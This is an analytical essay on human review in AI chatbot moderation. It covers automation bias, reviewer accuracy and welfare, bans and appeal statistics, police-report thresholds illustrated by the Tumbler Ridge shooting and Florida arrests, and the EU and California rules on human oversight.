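Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested it on subjective labelling tasks with 410 people. Those who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade language models, the models appeared more accurate.

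Experts can also be misled by incorrect AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had training in AI. Each doctor worked through six invented cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of doctors who got correct advice throughout.

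Every case in the queue has already been flagged as a violation, so automation bias mostly hurts harmless users. If the 93 reviewers accepted the flag without reviewing the case 10% of the time and judged the rest as carefully as before, they would confirm 1,450 false flags a day instead of 500. Of these, 1,000 would come from the unreviewed cases and 450 from mistakes in the rest.

Some reviewers use AI to judge outputs even when their employer forbids it. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) reports on an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that contractors reviewing OpenAI-related outputs had lost their jobs or projects for using AI tools despite explicit bans. This is worse than ordinary carelessness if the company uses the reviewers' labels to correct a model judge. In the earlier example, reviewers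 found violations in 0.6% of the small sample and the judge flagged 2.1%. If the reviewers had secretly copied the judge's verdict on a random 30% of cases, their rate would have been 1.05%, and the corrected estimate for all traffic would have risen from 0.5% to 0.95%.

### When people and machines do worse together

A reviewer with a machine's advice may do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

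The losses came from tasks in which people chose between given options, such as making a diagnosis or spotting a fake. Reviewing flags is this kind of task. When the task was to create something, such as a text, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but few experiments tested this and the gain was not statistically significant.

Whether people and software did better together than either did alone also depended on which was more accurate to begin with. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and people with the software's help 69%. In another, on telling bird species apart, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are better than the software at a task are probably also better at noticing when it is wrong.

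These results are evidence against letting reviewers overrule a model on every case when the model is usually more accurate. They apply less to a cascade, in which software decides most cases alone and people see only some, because in most of the experiments one person saw the model's answer to every case and then made the final choice. Learning to defer avoids this arrangement by sending each case to the person or the model, whichever is likely to judge it better. Language models have also improved a lot since 2023, so the tasks on which people alone are more accurate than models may have changed. A provider would have to compare its reviewers with its model on its own cases, separately for each type of harm.

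### Planted cases and blind review

A provider can measure a reviewer's recall directly by planting exchanges with known answers among the real ones. Ordinary work can't provide this measurement because nobody knows which violations the reviewer missed. If recall is about 80%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 250 planted violations. At three per reviewer per day, it would take four months to measure one reviewer's recall, or a day to measure the overall recall of a team of 93.

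Planted cases may also improve performance. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to help people find rare targets. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, nor did having them search in pairs. The only change that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they were right. The bursts also raised false alarms, so a provider that uses them should have a second person check before it penalises anyone.

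*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards also weaken the rare-target effect, and the study on intrinsic motivation and false feedback reports that intrinsic motivation and false feedback each reduce it. An employer that misled its reviewers about their performance would soon lose their trust, though false feedback may be acceptable in a laboratory. Planted cases have to look real, because reviewers who recognise them will do better on them than on the rest. Staff must also exclude planted cases when estimating how common violations are.

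A second reviewer is most useful if she doesn't know the first one's verdict. Suppose a ban requires two people to agree, and each wrongly confirms 5% of false flags. If their errors were independent, 25 harmless users a day would be banned instead of 500. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the number would be about 170. Second reviewers would need to read only the roughly 8,200 cases that the first reviewers confirmed, which would take 41 more people. But they would also wrongly dismiss up to 770 true violations, so a third reviewer should settle disagreements.

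The same principle applies to the automated result. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians first recorded whether the chatbot had met each safety criterion, then saw the automated result and recorded whether they agreed with it. A review tool could reveal the automated screen's score only after the reviewer has entered a verdict, and keep both the first and final verdicts. If the final verdicts match the automated result much more often than the first ones do, the provider can check a sample of the changed verdicts to see whether they improved. Hiding the score slows the review of long conversations, since the reviewer has to find the worrying passage without help.

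Hiding the score doesn't prevent automation bias if reviewers know that every case in the queue was flagged. The provider could mix the 18,550 flagged cases with the 10,000 random exchanges from its daily audit. About 30% of the combined queue would be violations, so violations would no longer be rare for auditors, and reviewers could infer much less from a case being in the queue. The 93 reviewers and 50 auditors could share the work without extra staff. I have found no test of this arrangement on chatbot conversations, but it follows from the evidence on rare targets and automation bias.

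Specialist queues help when the answer depends on knowledge, as with the vet and the cocoa mulch, but less when experts disagree, as the psychiatrists did about suicide. For disputed cases, it may be better to have two specialists judge separately and record the reasons for any disagreement, so the company can see whether the case needs more facts or a clearer policy.

### Harm to reviewers

Accuracy also depends on the reviewers' condition. Before ChatGPT's release, workers in Kenya labelled disturbing texts for its safety filter through the outsourcing company Sama. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*, drawing on a Time investigation, says they took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour and read 150 to 250 passages a day. Counselling was reportedly available, but the workers still suffered lasting emotional effects. PC Gamer's *To make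 an AI chat bot behave* reports that they described themselves as "mentally scarred".

More recent accounts are similar. Twelve current and former workers at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, said they regularly encountered sexually explicit material, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Futurism's *Grok's Populi*. The Google contractor with the ten-minute limit had panic attacks and said her employer gave her no mental health support. In the Pulitzer Center's report, a woman called Sarah felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. These accounts don't show how common such harm is among reviewers, but the Kenyan workers' daily load was close to the 200 cases in the worked example.

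For images, a simple change to the display can help. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, a study in a live review operation, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that showing images in grey significantly changed their emotional impact, but blurring them completely made the work harder. Text has no obvious equivalent, so the main protection is to reduce how much each reviewer reads.

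Rotation does this by moving people between difficult and ordinary material. It may also help with mind wandering, although the experiment by Dewis and colleagues didn't test this effect. In the worked example, each of the 93 reviewers sees about 92 real violations a day. If they shared a queue with the 50 auditors, each person would see about 60. Hash matching can remove known abuse images before anyone sees them again.

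Summaries also reduce exposure, since a reviewer can often dismiss a case without reading the full conversation. But if a machine-written summary describes a user as dangerous, the reviewer may accept that judgment. One compromise is to have the summary describe what happened without the model's verdict, and to require the reviewer to read the key passages before confirming a serious violation.

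## Acting on a review: bans, appeals, crisis alerts and police reports

When a reviewer confirms a violation, the company has to decide how to respond. Its options range from a more careful answer, which software can give without human involvement, to a police report, which the company can't take back.

### Who decides each step

| Action | Who decides | Can the company undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
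| Safer or blocked answer | Software | Yes, and the user can rephrase |
| Ending a chat | Software | Yes, and little is lost |
| Warning | Software or a reviewer | Mostly |
| Ban | Software or a reviewer | Yes, on appeal, but often days later |
| Alert to a parent | Software and a reviewer | No |
| Police report about a threat | A reviewer, with experts for difficult cases | No |

OpenAI added to the automatic steps in October 2026. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. If the user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also become more cautious with information that someone could misuse.

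Software probably makes most ban decisions too, given how many there are. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If a person spent 2.4 minutes on each, Anthropic would need about 315 reviewers working every day on bans alone. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety says that bans for violence result from human review.

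OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them in rare cases when its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Since July 2026 these parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. For adults, OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon let users name a trusted contact for it to notify when they might need support. An alert can reach someone who knows the user far better than a reviewer does. It can also make things worse if the teenager is afraid of the parent, which a reviewer may not be able to tell from the chat.

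Threats to others are handled differently from threats of suicide. Under an earlier OpenAI policy, Gizmodo reported, ChatGPT directed users who wrote about hurting themselves towards help, while plans to hurt someone else went to a reviewer, who could contact the police.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common than reports of threats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 in the first half of 2026, all sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same period, of which 12,614 came from hash matching. A hash match is strong evidence by itself, but threats have no equivalent, because the same sentence may come from a killer, a novelist or someone who is briefly angry.

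### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An OpenAI vice president wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). They had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert Canadian police about a user's violent ChatGPT messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. OpenAI's rule at the time required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded that the case did not meet it.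 OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not detect her. On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and injured about 25, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She then killed herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public.

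Detection therefore worked for the first account. The screen flagged it, people read it, and some of them recognised the danger. A more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, because the case had already reached the people who could act on it, and the threshold for a police report kept them from acting.

O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria. The company still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary writes that OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the company may have loosened them before the attack. If it did, reviewing the cases it had closed under the old criteria could have resurfaced this one. A company that changes its threshold should routinely do such a review, at least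 for accounts it banned over violence, since these are far fewer than flags.

The second account is harder to explain. In a court filing in December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). At least some of these responses came after the ban, because OpenAI also describes her complaints about updates from autumn 2025. The model was apparently detecting dangerous prompts on an account that no reviewer knew belonged to a banned user. Counting refusals per account might have brought the account to a reviewer's attention even if the system for recognising returning users had failed completely. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag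 violence.

Checks for banned users who return can also flag the wrong person. A new account that shares only a device or an internet connection with a banned one may belong to the banned user or to their sister. A match this weak is too little to ban someone on, but it is a good reason for human review, especially when the earlier ban was for violence.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the province alleges the review team recommended telling the police and the company's leaders refused. The province also argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested either claim, and the second would be hard to prove. Officers who visited in June 2025 might have found weapons or started an investigation, or they might have left after speaking to an 18-year-old who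 denied everything.

OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised in a local newspaper for not reporting the account. OpenAI makes a similar legal argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

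Outsiders may soon be able to judge the decision. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered the conversations made public. According to Bot Mutiny, the order covers the court papers that quote them, with narrow redactions, and the two sides still have to settle what happens to the complete logs.

### Two arrests in Florida

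OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida, to the FBI. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in the car park of her gym and shooting her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, and a reviewer read them before the company made the report.

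In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of Zhou's messages, according to iFeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today report. An officer who read them thought Zhou was rehearsing and planning, not just venting vaguely. The police checked that the woman was safe and learned that Zhou had been harassing her for weeks from a series of phone numbers, and that she had kept screenshots. In August, Zhou pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation.

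The report probably protected her, but it is weak evidence on whether a lower threshold would work, because Zhou had given a target, a means and a date, which met even the strict version of the rule. The police also had evidence from the victim that OpenAI's reviewers could not see. If he set his deadline in March, it had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the messages, so even a clear case can move slowly. Some of what he wrote may also have been untrue. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

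*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and Anthropic judged the threat credible and reported her. The police arrested her for making a written threat, a serious crime in Florida. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary. Wilkins mentions no weapon and no threat sent to anybody else. The report may have saved lives if she meant the threat, but if she didn't, she faces prison for something she thought nobody would read.

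Such reports are rare compared with the number of users. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or two or three a day. That is roughly one for every 6 million of its about 1.2 billion weekly users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. The number would be much more useful if OpenAI also published how many cases reviewers considered, how many of the reports led the police to act, and how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless. It could include these figures in its first Community Safety Report, which it plans to publish in early 2027.

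### Flags and reports that led to no action

The parents of a 16-year-old boy who killed himself in April 2025 sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nobody intervened and the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times.

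If the allegation is right, this failure came earlier in the process than the one in June 2025. At Tumbler Ridge, people considered the case and decided that it fell short of a rule. In the Raine case, the flags apparently led to no action beyond the model's own answers. OpenAI introduced parental alerts a few months after the boy's death, so a flag of this kind can now lead to an alert if the parents have linked their accounts.

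Another lawsuit alleges that human review made things worse. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing as Jane Doe says OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was targeting. The police eventually arrested him, and he faced charges over bomb threats and an assault with a deadly weapon. The complaint gives only one side, but if it is accurate, the reviewers were wrong to overrule the software.

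Doe also reported the man to OpenAI. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then took no action against him. A victim's report should reach a reviewer quickly because it contains facts that no screen can find in the text and, unlike most random flags, comes from a named person who says the threats are real.

OpenAI did badly in the one small test of its reporting channel. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old girl and sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content. Within two weeks they got one reply, which arrived after seven days. It didn't identify the report it was about, address the harmful content or give any next steps. The test used one account on one day, and the researchers had got some of the answers by saying they were for a presentation, so it can't show how often OpenAI ignores reports. The result does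 make the number of user reports a doubtful measure of harm, because people who get no reply will probably stop reporting.

### How low to set the threshold for a police report

Let *q* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, *V* the harm the attack would do, *e* the chance that a police report prevents it, and *F* the harm of reporting someone who would have done nothing. A report is worthwhile when *qeV* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*. For small *q*, this is roughly

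*q* > *F* / (*eV*).

Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a false report, and the police would prevent one attack in ten. The company should then report any user with at least a 0.1% chance of attacking, even if 999 out of 1,000 such users are harmless. This is the main argument for a low threshold, and it's a strong one. A rule that requires a credible and imminent threat presumably sets a much higher threshold.

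The police can also combine what the company knows with facts from elsewhere. The Decoder reports that Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Neither company could see her activity on the other's platform. A ban without a report may leave everyone knowing less than before, because the user continues under another name or with another company's assistant.

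The argument against is partly about numbers. In the following example, reviewers confirm violent content in 20,000 accounts a year, and 20 of their users are planning attacks. The stricter rule produces 800 reports a year, which is close to OpenAI's recent rate, but the other figures are invented.

| | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Users reported | 800 | 8,000 |
| Reported users who are planning attacks | 10 | 16 |
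| Harmless users reported | 790 | 7,984 |
| Planned attacks not reported | 10 | 4 |

Under the looser rule, 0.2% of reported users are planning an attack, which is above the 0.1% threshold. But the company should look at the 7,200 extra reports separately. Only six of them, or about 0.08%, involve a planned attack, which is below the threshold. The best rule in this example lies somewhere between the two rules, and the company can find it only if the police share how the extra reports turn out.

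False reports may also do more harm than *F* seems to allow for. Officers who expect an armed attacker can frighten or injure a harmless person, and thousands of weak reports would take up time the police need for strong ones. OpenAI's reviewers, who already can't keep up according to the Pulitzer Center, would have more files to prepare.

Users who are never reported also lose privacy. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Zhou case, raises the concern that people who fear monitoring will censor themselves and so hide the risks the company wants to find. Someone with violent thoughts who confides in an assistant may calm down or accept advice to see a doctor. If he stops confiding, neither the assistant nor the reviewers can help him. In the formula, these effects belong in *F*. If they make a false report ten times as harmful, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 1%.

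Nobody seems to have measured how many people would stop seeking help. The Tumbler Ridge filings contain one piece of evidence that users react to stricter treatment. According to OpenAI, after a series of cautious answers, the shooter wrote that she disliked the updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This concerns a single user, and OpenAI offered it in its defence, but it fits the worry that strictness moves some dangerous people out of sight.

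The case for a somewhat lower threshold than the one in force in June 2025 still looks stronger, mainly because mass killings are so much worse than mistaken police visits. OpenAI has accepted this for the Tumbler Ridge account. The case for a very low threshold is weak, because it would burden thousands of harmless people and its benefit depends on what the police can do with a vague report. A company can also separate the decision to keep investigating from the decision to call the police, which the old rule treated as one. A moderate risk could be enough to send a case to experts or to keep watching for the user's return, while a police report would require a higher risk. When several trained reviewers want to call the police, as apparently happened in June 2025, a manager who refuses should at least have to write down why and look at the case again a few weeks later.

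### What appeals reveal about wrongful bans

Bans are far more common than police reports, and appeals give some evidence of how often bans are wrong. Anthropic publishes the numbers of banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* covers the previous half-year.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
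| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

If every overturned ban was wrong, at least 0.37% of the bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong. The true share is probably higher, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and others lose when the second reviewer makes the same mistake as the first.

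People choose whether to appeal, and someone who has done nothing wrong has more reason to do so than someone running a thousand fake accounts. The 10.6% therefore can't be applied to all 11.4 million banned accounts, which would give 1.2 million wrongful bans. If *b* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win, the 42,000 successful appeals imply 42,000/*b* wrongful bans.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
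|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.74% |
| 20% | 210,000 | 1.8% |
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The last row holds if wrongly banned users appeal as often as other banned users and always win. They probably appeal more often, so the true share is probably below 10.6%, but a higher share is still consistent with the published figures.

Appeals can still show that an error estimate from another source is too low, but they can't confirm that it is right. In the worked example with 93 reviewers, the provider penalises 8,195 users a day, of whom 500 are harmless. Suppose the provider had tested its reviewers on planted cases and estimated that they penalise only 100 harmless users a day. If 150 users a day then won their appeals, the estimate would be too low, unless the provider was also restoring accounts that deserved a ban. If only 20 won, the estimate could be right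 or far too low, because nobody would know how many harmless users hadn't appealed.

An overturned ban isn't always wrongful, either. A company may give a first offender a second chance, or a reviewer may restore a dangerous account, as Doe says OpenAI did. Some of the 42,000 overturned bans may also date from before January, since users can appeal later. The true minimum may therefore be lower than 0.37%, though probably not by much.

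The change between the two periods is harder to interpret because the figures fit two explanations. Bans rose nearly eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold, while the share of users who appealed hardly moved. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, perhaps because it relied on a less precise screen to handle more traffic. It may also have started reviewing appeals more generously or more carefully, in which case the rise in overturned bans would be good news.

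### Re-reviewing bans at random

Re-reviewing a random sample would distinguish between these explanations. The provider would randomly select banned accounts, whether or not the users appealed, and mix in some accounts it never banned. A second reviewer would then judge each account without knowing the first verdict.

A small sample of bans can provide an estimate of the error rate, which the 398,000 appeals can't. If 20 of 1,000 bans turned out to be wrong, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. For 11.4 million bans, that is roughly 140,000 to 350,000 people wrongly banned. At ten minutes per account, one reviewer could check the sample in about 21 working days.

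The second reviewer's mistakes matter because most bans are probably correct. If she wrongly clears 1% of the justified bans, she will count about 30 wrongful bans in the sample instead of 20. A third reviewer should check each ban that the second one would reverse, which adds only a few dozen cases.

A single sample of all bans may hide large differences between types of ban. Many of the 11.4 million accounts were probably fakes created in bulk by software, which are easy to judge. If only 1% of bans followed from what someone wrote in a conversation, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The provider should draw a separate sample for each reason, with more cases where the judgement is difficult or a ban does the most damage. It also has to keep enough of each account's history for a second reviewer to reach a verdict, which means storing banned users' conversations for longer.

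A second reviewer can also re-check a random sample of the cases that reviewers dismissed. Nobody appeals a dismissal, so without this check the provider learns of a mistake only if the user causes harm and someone traces it back to the dismissed case. For threats of violence, the second reviewer could also record whether they would have called the police. If trained reviewers often disagree about whether the same case warrants a call, the company should rewrite the criteria before it changes the threshold.

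## What the law requires of human review

Random re-review of bans is voluntary. The law mostly requires a person to be involved when a user complains, and the main rules apply only in the European Union.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What a person must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA), complaints | Online platforms | Supervise decisions on complaints | In force since 2024 |
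| DSA, strictest tier | Very large platforms and search engines | Nothing further on individual cases | Starts for ChatGPT in January 2027 |
| EU data protection law | Anyone making significant automated decisions about people | Step in if the user asks | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Understand, override or stop the system | Originally due August 2026, delay proposed |
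| California's companion chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots | Nothing specific | In force since January 2026 |

### Complaints and notices under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users of an online platform have at least six months to complain about a removal or a closed account. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The original removal or closure can still be fully automatic. Staff may also read very little when supervising complaint decisions, since the Act sets no minimum time per case.

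An online platform is a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request. The GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT, fits this definition. A user whom OpenAI bans for something they typed in a private chat may have no right to complain under Article 20, because a private chat doesn't fit the definition.

OpenAI offers appeals anyway, but has become vaguer about who decides them. In its DSA report for 2024, it wrote that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. In its May 2026 statement, it says it "may reassess" a decision and doesn't mention a person. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without listing them.

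The right to complain is also limited to decisions about information that users provide. The dog owner who got a wrong answer about cocoa mulch has no such decision to challenge, because the model generated the answer and OpenAI took no action against her.

Other duties apply to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. ChatGPT is arguably one, since it keeps users' conversations. A hosting service that closes an account over content must give reasons and disclose any use of automation in the decision. It does not have to give reasons when the content is deceptive high-volume commercial content, an exception that probably covers many fake accounts created in bulk.

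A hosting service must also confirm that it has received a report of illegal content and tell the sender what it decided. The campaign group CCDH tested the channel OpenAI offers to EU users by sending 20 reports, and got one reply. But harmful advice about self-harm or dieting isn't always illegal, so the missing replies don't prove that OpenAI broke this rule.

The European rule on threats of violence may be stricter than OpenAI's. It requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the crime is only "likely to take place". OpenAI's rule requires an imminent risk, so it might not cover a planned attack that is likely but not imminent.

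The duty begins when the company becomes aware of the information, and a flag that no one has read may not count as awareness. A company that has people read more flagged conversations could therefore have to report more users. The Act doesn't require companies to look for this information, because Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users write.

The DSA also requires a contact point for users that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as this contact point, along with an American toll-free number. This presumably satisfies the rule only if European users can reach a person through one of them.

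### What ChatGPT's designation changes

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI counted an average of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to 30 September.

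The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. The designation clearly covers answers based on a web search, but it is less clear whether it covers answers the model generates without searching.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" of the search engine, and OpenAI must assess the risks of related systems too. OpenAI's statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, describes only "ChatGPT search" as a search service under the Act. If OpenAI's reading prevails, the new duties might cover the mulch answer if the model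 looked it up but not if it relied on memory.

The new duties begin four months after notification, so OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It will have to assess the risks its service poses, including those to public health, minors and users' mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The risk assessment must cover the design of the service, so unlike the complaint rules, it can address bad answers that users didn't ask for.

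The designation does not add a right to a human decision, because Article 20 applies to online platforms and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. A user who loses an account over a private chat is therefore in much the same position as before, although auditors and the Commission will be able to examine how OpenAI's moderation works.

### Data protection, the AI Act and California

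Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with them, if they explicitly consent, or if a law permits it. In the first two cases, they can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

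Losing an account that holds two years of paid work might be significant enough for the rule on solely automated decisions to apply, but losing one used to write the occasional birthday poem probably is not. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied the rule to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. It found that human involvement in some of these decisions was little more than symbolic, so they counted as solely automated. European regulators say that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. A reviewer who confirms every ban after a glance would not meet that standard.

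The EU AI Act has the most detailed rule on human oversight. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. But "high-risk" refers mainly to safety parts of regulated products and to listed uses, such as choosing job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and policing.

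Few consumer chatbots fall under Article 14, because a general assistant is not normally intended for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act. A company that sold the same model as a tool for ranking job applicants would have to comply. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* says OpenAI's existing duties under the Act concern general-purpose models and AI-generated content. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses.

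California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services, and operators must publish its details. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. General assistants may fall under it, since some people use them for company. Anthropic publishes a suicide and self-harm protocol for Claude.

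From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The law doesn't require a person to review any of these conversations. The count will be hard to interpret, because a chatbot that misses more users in crisis will make fewer referrals. If two chatbots each have 10,000 users in crisis, and one detects 2,000 of them while the other detects 9,000, the first chatbot's users may appear to be safer.

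### What companies publish about accuracy

Article 15 of the DSA requires all but the smallest providers to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has since introduced standard templates, and the first reports using them were due in early 2026. The required figures include accuracy, precision and recall. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) studies the first reports from the eight largest social media platforms.

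The table compares some of these figures with the written parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports and with Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025).

| Report | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Only a relative improvement | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, cover letter for 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
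| Anthropic, overview for May–December 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Google Maps, first half of 2025 | 88% | Not given | Not given |
| Google Search spam detection, first half of 2025 | Not given | About 99% | Not given |
| Facebook, second half of 2025 | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube user content, second half of 2025 | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

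For 2024, OpenAI reported that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. OpenAI gave neither the starting nor the final value, so the improvement could be a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.20 to 0.28. It also said that experts regularly check its human reviewers, but did not say how often the reviewers are wrong.

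In the cover letter for 2025, OpenAI says only that human oversight and safeguards supplement its automated systems. In its overview, Anthropic describes its classifiers but not their errors, and notes that the Commission's format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Both companies refer readers to separate data templates for the detailed figures.

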